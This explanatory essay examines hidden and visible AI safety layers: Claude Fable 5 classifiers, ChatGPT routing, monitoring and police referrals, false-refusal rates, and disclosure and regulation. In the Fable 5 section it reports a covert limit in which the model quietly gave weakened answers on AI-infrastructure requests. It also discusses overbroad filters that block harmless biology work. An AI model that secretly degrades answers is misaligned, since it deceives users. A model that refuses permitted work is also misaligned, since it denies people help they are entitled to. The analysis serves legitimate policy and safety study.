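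When a classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model called Opus usually answers instead. In Claude's apps, a notice explains the switch and a label shows which model answered. Users can turn off automatic switching, but the classifier stays on, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation until the user edits the message or sends it to another model.

ChatGPT also switches models during sensitive parts of a conversation, such as when a user shows signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a router that sends these parts to models that OpenAI considers better at handling them.

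A trained refusal comes from the model that writes the answer, without a separate check. Developers reward the model during training for declining dangerous requests. The refusal may be partial. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as it safely can, which may mean giving a general answer without the dangerous details, according to *Helping people when they need it most* (2025).

Conversation monitoring can cover a user's behaviour over weeks or months. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says automated tools flag conversations, and trained staff then read them in context. Staff can dismiss the case, pass it on for a deeper investigation or ban the user, who can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. An update announced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) also makes ChatGPT's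 own answers depend more on the whole conversation.

Monitoring requires keeping records, which reduces privacy even for people it never flags. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It promised to log each time a person viewed this data and not to train new models on it.

### How often do the layers block harmless requests?

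The lowest published refusal rates come from classifiers with a narrow target. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested a system meant to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary Claude requests by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A successor described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic, or one request in 2,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million requests a day would refuse 50,000, nearly all of them probably harmless.

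Fable's classifiers cover a much wider range of topics, including most offensive cybersecurity and a large share of advanced biology. At launch, Anthropic said they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That figure includes requests the company meant to block, so it isn't a rate of false refusals, and Anthropic did not say how many of the flagged requests were harmless.

An average also doesn't show which users are affected. Suppose 3 per cent of sessions are about biology, and the classifier flags all of them and nothing else. The average is only 3 per cent, but a biologist gets the weaker model every time, while a novelist never notices the filter. Something like this happened when Anthropic launched Fable 5. It deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at first so that it could release the model for other uses without waiting weeks or months for a more precise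 classifier.

In August 2026 Anthropic updated the biology classifier, which cut biology-related switches by about 85 per cent in its own tests. People asking about symptoms or lab results should have benefited most. Anthropic still doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research or drug development, because the classifier deliberately blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design. A vaccine researcher would call such a block a false refusal, while Anthropic would consider it correct because the same request could help someone make a weapon. Any published rate of false refusals therefore depends on whose definition is used.

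Anthropic also charges some users for certain requests, including those about biology, that its classifiers block before Fable has written anything. It says this disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that its false positive rates are lowest in the categories where it charges. Someone whose harmless question is blocked still pays for the refusal, and pays again if Opus answers.

### Who can use the model with fewer filters?

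Anthropic sells the same model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

This lets organisations opt out of the filter, but only if Anthropic approves them. An established laboratory has a good chance of qualifying, while an amateur or student with an equally innocent purpose may have no practical way to apply. The arrangement also makes the filter unusually easy to notice, because buyers can read in the announcement that the public version is the restricted one.

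People with ordinary ChatGPT accounts have no comparable choice about conversation monitoring. Those who object can use a different product or run a downloadable model on their own computer, though running one takes some skill and the model is usually weaker.

### Why did Apple drop its plan to scan photos?

The best-known dispute over unseen digital checks predates ChatGPT. On 5 August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would turn each photo into a short code and compare that code with codes from child protection organisations. After about 30 matches, an Apple employee would review the images and, if they were illegal, report the account to a US clearing house for such cases.

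Apple estimated that the system would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year. But the critics' main argument was that a government could order Apple to add other images to the list, such as political posters, and that users could not find out. More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to abandon the plan. The company postponed it on 3 September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had cancelled the plan.

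Other large companies had been scanning photos on their own servers for years with far less protest. Apple's plan covered similar material, since it would have checked only photos being uploaded to its servers, but the check would have run on people's own devices. Critics thought scanning should stay off those devices, because software that can inspect photos before an upload could later inspect photos that nobody uploads.

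The public may not have shared their view. In a survey of Germans published in 2023, Lisa Geierhaas and colleagues found that most would accept scanning on their own devices to fight child abuse or terrorism. Support fell sharply for lesser crimes, and only about a fifth of the supporters had no worries about abuse of the system. Because iPhone owners never got to choose, Apple's withdrawal is much weaker evidence of their views than of what organised experts and campaigners would not accept.

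Fears that innocent people would be flagged had some basis. In 2022 The New York Times reported that Google had closed the account of a San Francisco father who photographed his young son's genitals for a doctor. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account, and he lost years of emails and photos. Apple's system would probably not have flagged him, because it looked only for copies of known images, whereas Google's software could also identify new ones.

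### Did ChatGPT switch models secretly?

In September 2025, paying ChatGPT users complained that the service was switching their conversations to a model they had not chosen. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes many Reddit complaints that this happened when a conversation turned to emotional or legal matters. Many of these users preferred GPT-4o, an older model with a warmer style, and felt they were paying for something they no longer received.

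OpenAI had already said on 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which spend longer working out an answer. But The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that the company first presented this as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described a broader system that covered "sensitive and emotional topics". A subscriber who had read the first announcement could reasonably have been surprised by Turley's description.

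Turley said in a statement, republished by the programmer Simon Willison (Willison (2025)), that each switch was temporary and applied to a single message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. That is weak disclosure, because few people would think to ask unless they already suspected a change. Critics were right that OpenAI gave no clear notice in the conversation, though wrong that it hid the system altogether.

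OpenAI later made the switch easier to see. A discussion on its developer forum, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), quotes an OpenAI explanation that users will "sometimes" see a note under a reply saying it came from GPT-5. The note answers the objection about secrecy, but it doesn't help an adult who would rather discuss a divorce with the model they picked.

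### Why did a limit on 0.03 per cent of traffic cause such anger?

Anthropic's Fable 5 is a better case than ChatGPT for distinguishing objections to filters from objections to hiding them. The model came out on 9 June 2026 with announced restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, and another limit that users could not see. If someone asked for help with certain work on building advanced AI, such as infrastructure for training large models, Fable would deliberately give a weakened answer without telling them.

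The company disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a technical document about its safety, and researchers found it within hours. Anthropic expected the limit to affect roughly 0.03 per cent of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called it "secret sabotage", and some AI safety experts who usually side with the company also criticised it.

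By the next day Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. Two days after the launch it revised its *System Card* (2026), which now notes that an earlier version described the original safeguards. Requests in this category now switch to Opus with the same kind of notice as requests in the other categories.

Fable's visible filters triggered in up to 5 per cent of sessions. If sessions and traffic are roughly comparable, that is well over a hundred times the share of traffic the hidden limit was expected to affect. The visible filters also drew complaints, including from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic and called them "a little too trigger-happy". The hidden limit lasted less than two days, but the company kept the visible filters and adjusted them over the following months.

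Secrecy was probably the main reason, though not the only one. A researcher who is refused knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets a quietly weakened answer may pursue the wrong approach and has reason to doubt every other answer. However, the people affected were AI developers with large online followings, and some also objected that Anthropic was restricting work it continued to do itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads a non-profit AI research group, argued that this would increase the imbalance of power, and a visible notice doesn't address that objection.

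### Why did people object to police reports?

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI mentioned in a long post about mental health that its staff reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company might tell the police. It was not referring self-harm cases to them, because of the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT.

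Al-Sibai, writing for the technology site Futurism, reported that people were "incensed". Some worried that someone could impersonate another person and type threats to send armed police to the victim's home. Others saw a contradiction with remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had said in July that conversations with ChatGPT should have the same kind of privacy as conversations with a therapist or lawyer. But therapists in many places must report serious threats, so a narrow exception for violence contradicts his remarks less than it seems to.

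OpenAI was already considering such reports before the post drew attention to them. Its later letter to the Canadian government says that staff reviewed one account in June 2025, partly to decide whether to tell the police. They banned the user but did not refer the account to the police.

### Should OpenAI have called the police before Tumbler Ridge?

The account belonged to the person who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Within two weeks, OpenAI faced criticism for telling nobody about a user's conversations that it had read and thought serious enough for a ban, the opposite of the complaint it had faced in August.

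In a letter to Canada's AI minister, the company's vice-president of global policy said that an automated system flagged the account and that human reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2026).

O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without naming a target, a method and a time. She said OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria. She also disclosed that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account, which the company's system for detecting banned users had missed. OpenAI found that account only after the attacker's name became public.

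OpenAI defended its high threshold by arguing that enforcing such a policy too widely can cause distress, for example when police turn up at somebody's home, according to the Canadian news site Seek Your Sounds. False alarms are a serious problem at this scale. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. If automated screening catches 90 of those and wrongly flags one ordinary user in every 10,000, it produces about 10,000 false alarms, or more than 100 for each real case it catches. Human reviewers can dismiss most of them, but angry fiction and real plans can look alike.

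This argument is a better reason for careful review than for silence in this case. Automated screening had flagged the Tumbler Ridge account, and human reviewers had then judged it bad enough to ban. Such cases must be far rarer than automated flags. OpenAI could have referred more of them without sending the police to thousands of homes, though it hasn't published the figures that would show how many more.

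Altman apologised to the town in April 2026. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". In early September lawyers announced 30 new lawsuits by witnesses to the shooting, and Eby said they resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). The province filed its own lawsuit in California on 21 September, asserting that one phone call to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026)).

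A call to the police could have helped, but nobody can show that it would have. Eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, and the police would have needed grounds to act. The lawsuits may establish what the conversations contained, which would make it easier to judge the reviewers' decision.

Privacy is also part of this dispute. The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) says it gives governments user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. Refusing to hand over records informally, months after the attack, would be consistent with that policy and also convenient for a company defending itself in court.

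### Who else says the layers do too little?

Apple gave in to opposition from 90 groups and abandoned its plan to check photos for images of child abuse. In December 2024, a woman who had been abused as a child sued the company for dropping the plan, on behalf of victims whose images still circulated. No version of the plan could have satisfied both her and the 90 groups.

Parents have brought similar complaints against chatbot companies. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that its systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but never ended the conversations or alerted anyone. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. On the day of the lawsuit, the company acknowledged in its post on mental health that some content had got through because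 its classifiers had rated it as less serious than it was.

OpenAI has since added parental controls. Parents can't read their teenager's conversations, but they may receive an alert if the system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The controls are a compromise between the two kinds of complaint, and they work only for families that link their accounts.

Chatbots' answers about elections raised the separate question of whether the safeguards were running at all. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good before the US midterm elections. In October, 14 per cent of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT.

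Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, through which other companies build Claude into their products. The non-profit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website, which weakens this explanation. Even if Anthropic is right, its reply is not very reassuring, because someone who asks an app about polling hours can't tell which company's model it uses or which safeguards are on. The two routes can differ. According to Anthropic's help page, automatic switching to Opus is on by default in Claude's own apps but not for developers.

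American regulators have begun to ask for records that the public can't see. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

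An investigation doesn't establish that either company broke the law, but it could produce evidence that users and journalists can't collect, such as how often a classifier fails or how many flagged conversations staff read. The commission is asking about both safeguards and privacy, so it may also have to decide how much monitoring is reasonable. A company could be at fault for monitoring too little or too much.

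### What do surveys and usage figures show?

Broad surveys show strong support for AI safety in general. In 2025 Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. About 80 per cent chose the rules. But the question combined safety with data security, and the two conflict when companies monitor conversations. Someone who wants both could choose the rules and still be furious to learn that an employee had read their messages.

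In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about six in ten Americans said they would like more control over how AI is used in their lives. This could mean they want stricter filters, or a way to turn them off. Neither Gallup's question nor Pew's mentioned blocked answers, staff reading chats or reports to the police.

Answers to a more specific question would depend heavily on its wording. "Should an AI company warn the police if a user is planning a shooting?" implies that the company has identified the right person. "Should an AI company's staff be able to read your private conversations and report you to the police?" leaves out why they would do it. Both describe the policy that OpenAI disclosed in August 2025, and most people could sensibly answer yes to the first and no to the second. A fairer question would include how many innocent people the company expects to report for each real threat,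 but OpenAI has not published that number.

People's behavior is clearer than their opinions. ChatGPT kept growing despite the anger on Reddit and social media. OpenAI said the service had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, when the company disclosed the police reports, and 800 million in early October, after the complaints about switching models. Continued use is a weak kind of acceptance, though. Many of those users had probably never heard of either dispute, and the growth figures don't show how many people stayed but stopped telling ChatGPT anything private.

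## Which lessons carry over to AI safety layers?

The history of unseen safety processes in food and water suggests that an AI company should disclose a safeguard early, explain its benefit, offer an opt-out, let independent bodies measure the results, answer critics quickly and correct errors openly. This advice is based on votes, auctions and sales figures, none of which involved AI. It applies to a chatbot only where the conditions that made it work for food or water also hold, and they often don't.

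### Should companies disclose a safeguard early?

Grocers dropped lean finely textured beef within weeks of a critical news report, while plain labels on genetically modified food did not frighten Vermonters. The closest AI case is similar. Anthropic gave up Fable 5's hidden limit within two days but kept its visible filters.

Experiments on disclosing AI use seem to suggest the opposite. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Participants consistently had less trust in people who said they had used AI for their work. According to the abstract of the research article, *The transparency dilemma*, trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. But people lost even more trust when a third party exposed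 their AI use.

These experiments test the disclosure of AI use, not of safeguards. Someone who discloses AI use admits that a machine did work others expected a person to do. ChatGPT's users already know they are talking to a machine, so telling them about a classifier doesn't involve a similar admission. The finding about exposure is more relevant because it matches what happened with beef and Fable 5, but applying it to safeguards is still an argument by analogy.

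The amount of detail in a disclosure can also affect trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that only detailed disclosures of AI use lowered trust in news articles, although readers said they preferred detailed versions or the option to see more. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) describes a 34-person experiment in which a one-line label did not reduce trust but left readers searching the text for signs of AI.

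Disclosing AI use sometimes increases trust. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study of research abstracts in which readers who saw no disclosure speculated about where the text came from, while a disclosure ended the speculation and increased trust. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports that disclosure in advertising increased trust in some cases and reduced it in others, and notes that the main experiments used American, Dutch and British participants.

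### Does disclosure help people get around a filter?

Publishing a description of an AI filter can help people look for a way past it, a risk that a water utility doesn't face when it publishes its chlorine dose. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks across 181 image-recognition models. The attacker prepared a slightly altered picture on a substitute model, then used it to fool the target model. Attacks generally worked better when both models had defences or neither did, so knowing whether the target was defended could help an attacker. This advantage was much smaller when the target was defended. The study did not test chatbots.

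Secrecy can also do harm. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025) argues that if disclosure feels risky, the system may have weaknesses that its makers should fix instead of hiding. Outsiders also can't judge how well a company protected its system if they don't know what protections it used. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws a similar lesson from computer security, but recommends warning those who can fix a specific flaw before making it public.

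Hiding a classifier that refuses requests achieves little, because anyone it blocks can see that something stopped them. But most users never see any sign of conversation monitoring. Telling them about it could make a dangerous person more careful, but it also lets everyone else take the monitoring into account when they decide what to type. Water chlorination is no guide to this choice, because chlorinating water creates no record of who drinks it.

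### What do companies have to disclose?

Of the American rules considered here, California's are the most specific. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework explaining how they reduce catastrophic risks, check whether their protections are adequate and use outside assessors. With each new model, developers must publish its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

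Companies can remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but they generally must describe the kind of information they removed and why. They must also keep the full version for five years. This is a useful check because *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that developers may be reluctant to publish evidence of weak safety practices.

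That section of the code doesn't require a company to publish how often it blocks harmless requests or how many conversations its staff read. An irradiation label appears on the package, but the information the code does require doesn't have to appear in the product. A company can put it in a system card posted online, even one as long as the card that mentioned Fable 5's hidden limit.

The European Commission describes the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign should publish high-level summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when this is needed to reduce risks. This condition leaves more room for judgement than California's rule does.

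Some companies also publish "AI nutrition labels", which list facts such as a model's provider and data sources. Most have no standard format, as *Position* (2026) points out, so they are harder to compare than food labels.

### Can companies explain a benefit that goes to someone else?

Telling people that irradiation reduces harmful bacteria increased acceptance of irradiated meat more than reassuring them about radioactivity did. People who buy irradiated beef get safer food themselves, but a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons mostly protects people other than the user. A biologist may get a worse answer so that others face a slightly smaller risk of an attack.

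People accept some processes that mainly protect others. Folic acid in flour protects babies, though most people who eat the bread will never be pregnant. But the bread tastes the same, whereas someone refused an answer knows they have lost something. Safeguards against self-harm are easier to explain because they can protect the user or the user's child. Other safeguards mainly protect other people, so a company that describes every safeguard as "for your safety" will sometimes be wrong.

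How a chatbot refuses may matter more than the reason it gives. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 Americans to imagine having an innocent or harmful purpose, then rate a chatbot's replies. Participants rated flat refusals worst and refusals with explanations somewhat better. Giving general information without usable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The participants' imagined purpose made almost no difference to their ratings.

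However, these partial answers were deliberately vague and included no notice that anything was missing. Participants rated them immediately, so the experiment couldn't show how they would feel if they found out later. Fable 5's hidden limit suggests that some would be angry. Stating openly what a partial answer leaves out might avoid this, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of doing so.

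Another approach is to make the danger visible. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a browser extension that flagged worrying chatbot behaviour and let users decide what to do. Nearly all of the 45 participants said using it for two weeks had made them more aware of possible harms. Its effect on their trust and behaviour was less consistent.

### Would an opt-out defeat the purpose?

Iodised salt succeeded while plain salt remained on sale, and a person who avoids fluoride doesn't cause tooth decay in other people. But someone who turns off an AI system's weapons filter could harm others, and people who intend harm have the strongest reason to turn it off.

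Suppose a chatbot has ten million users, 100 of whom want help with an attack. If 2 per cent of ordinary users opt out of the safety filter because they dislike false refusals, and all 100 dangerous users opt out too, the filter still restricts about 9.8 million people but none of those it was meant to stop.

A company can instead check who is asking, as Anthropic does with Mythos. This preserves most of the protection, but applicants have to give up some privacy. Automatically switching to another model during an emotional conversation is closer to the salt case because it mainly protects the user. The argument for letting adults refuse it is therefore stronger, though someone in acute distress may not be able to choose well.

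### Who could measure the results?

Calgary's voters could judge fluoridation by comparing their children's teeth with those of children in Edmonton. There is no comparable measure for AI safeguards. A company can count the requests it blocks, but that count doesn't show how much harm the blocking prevented, just as the litres of water a utility treats don't show how much tooth decay the fluoride prevented.

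It is especially hard to tell whether a filter works when the disasters it is meant to prevent are rare. Suppose a filter reduces the chance of a major AI-assisted attack from 2 per cent a year to 1 per cent. The chance of ten years without such an attack would be about 90 per cent with the filter and 82 per cent without it. So we would learn very little from ten attack-free years about whether the filter worked, even though it had halved the annual risk.

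Experts also agree less about AI safeguards than they did about chlorine. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists potentially ambiguous safety goals among the difficulties of regulating AI. Even the definition of a false refusal is open to dispute. Fluoridation lost votes when opponents made a small disagreement among experts look large. By analogy, an AI company that claims experts agree may be in a worse position than fluoridation's supporters were, because its critics would not need to exaggerate the disagreement.

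Independent bodies could still measure how often a filter blocks harmless requests, how often it misses test attacks and whether it is switched on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of AI companies' safety and security practices. These measurements would resemble checking whether a dairy heated its milk to 72 °C, which inspectors can do without knowing how many illnesses the heating prevented. Unlike with filters, though, scientists already know what that temperature does to the bacteria.

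### Is food or drug regulation a good model?

Several writers have proposed an AI regulator modelled on the FDA. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* compares frontier AI to Clark Stanley's snake oil. In 1916, ten years after Congress required labels on food and drugs, government chemists found that his liniment was mainly mineral oil, and he had to pay a $20 fine.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) offers a better argument from the law professor Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. A regulator might likewise make AI companies produce evidence about their safeguards. Food irradiation shows that the incentive to produce evidence can be weak, because any firm could use an approval that another had paid for. An AI company seeking approval for its own model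 would have more to gain from paying for tests.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains why drug approval may not transfer easily to AI. Drug approval works partly because regulators can identify the product, know most of the harms to look for and can see that testing took place. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but developers and customers can modify an AI model. Tests also tend to cover only the dangers that people have already imagined. The paper's example is the bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

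They do not rule out AI approval, since better tests and oversight could change these conditions. Drug regulation has gaps too. They cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research.

Other critics worry more about delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that people blame regulators for approving a dangerous drug but not for the deaths of patients waiting for a useful one to be approved. It contrasts the 10 to 15 years needed to develop and register a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model often lasts. That comparison exaggerates how much of the time is due to regulators, because the drug figure includes the company's own research. The long-delayed irradiation petitions are better evidence that review itself can be slow.

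Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said companies should release future AI models after they have been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". But the order that followed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created only a voluntary process, in which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

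Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the review should be compulsory for cybersecurity, where testers can check fairly objectively whether a model exploits a known weakness. That check would measure what the model can do, so regulators would need a separate test of whether its safeguards stop someone from using that ability.

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) opposes FDA-style approval but thinks informal vetting can be worse. The government used export controls against Fable 5 and the related Mythos model, and Anthropic shut both down because it could not enforce the restrictions any other way. Fable returned weeks later with new guardrails. Londoño complains that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. A formal regulator would at least have had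 to give public reasons.

One food rule may transfer more easily. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) explains that European farmers and abattoirs must share information about risks with each other. A similar rule could require AI developers to tell businesses that build on their models which safeguards are active. That would help settle disputes like the one over Claude's safeguards in the election test.

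### Do quick answers and open corrections help?

In one experiment, a point-by-point reply to critics restored people's stated willingness to choose irradiated chicken. AI companies will often find such a reply harder to give. A detailed answer about a gap in a filter could help people exploit it, and an answer about a banned user could reveal private conversations. Anthropic responded quickly to the criticism of Fable 5 by changing the safeguard, so its response doesn't show that a better explanation would have worked.

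Chlorination kept its support after chemists discovered its by-products, but households had little choice about using chlorinated water. Chatbot users can switch to another service in minutes, so admitting a mistake might harm an AI company more than a water utility. This is also uncertain, because users may expect rival services to have similar problems.

Under California's rules, officials learn of some errors before the public does. Large developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The state must begin issuing annual anonymised reports by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. These may show users which problems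 are common but not which companies had them.

Companies can publish more than this. The sources listed in *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) include an OpenAI report about an agent that reached an external chatbot, and a September 2026 news story in which OpenAI confirmed another incident and said it was working on a framework for more disclosure.

### What could a provider tell users about a classifier?

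A provider whose classifier blocks help with dangerous pathogens may want to be open about the classifier without making it easier to evade. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) recommends publishing a system's design, evaluation methods and general hazards, but sharing filter thresholds and ways around the filter only through trusted channels. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes levels of access for outside evaluators, from a general list of safeguards to the classifier's thresholds, weights and training data.

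Based on that advice, the provider could divide the information like this. The figures are invented.

| Subject | What everyone could see | What only vetted testers would see |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A separate model checks for help with dangerous pathogens | The detailed rules and borderline examples |
| Blocking | It blocks 1 request in 2,000, and tells the user | The score that triggers a block |
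| False refusals | Reviewers judged 60 per cent of sampled blocks harmless | Results for narrow topics |
| Attacks | Who tested the classifier, when, and a general result | Methods that got past it |
| Privacy | Who may read blocked requests, and how long the provider keeps them | Test data with personal details removed |

If the service handles ten million requests a day, it blocks 5,000. To estimate how many of the blocked requests are harmless, independent reviewers could examine a random sample of 1,000 from the month's 150,000 blocks. If they judged 600 harmless, the true share would probably be between 57 and 63 per cent. The service would then be wrongly blocking about 3,000 requests a day, or 3 of every 10,000 it handles.

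This figure would help users judge the filter without showing anyone how to word a request that gets through. The provider would also need to publish the reviewers' definition of "harmless". For instance, reviewers could count the blocks that broke the provider's own rules and, separately, those that affected people with an apparently innocent purpose. The second count would be less certain because reviewers would have to infer each person's purpose.

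The provider could say which danger the classifier is meant to reduce and admit that nobody can measure the effect directly. It should not claim to know how many attacks the classifier has prevented.

The news experiments suggest putting a one-line notice in the chat with a link to the details, but they concerned AI-written articles. The provider could test the idea by randomly showing new users either the short notice or a longer one, then comparing how many understood the filter, trusted the service and kept using it. Both groups would be told about the filter.
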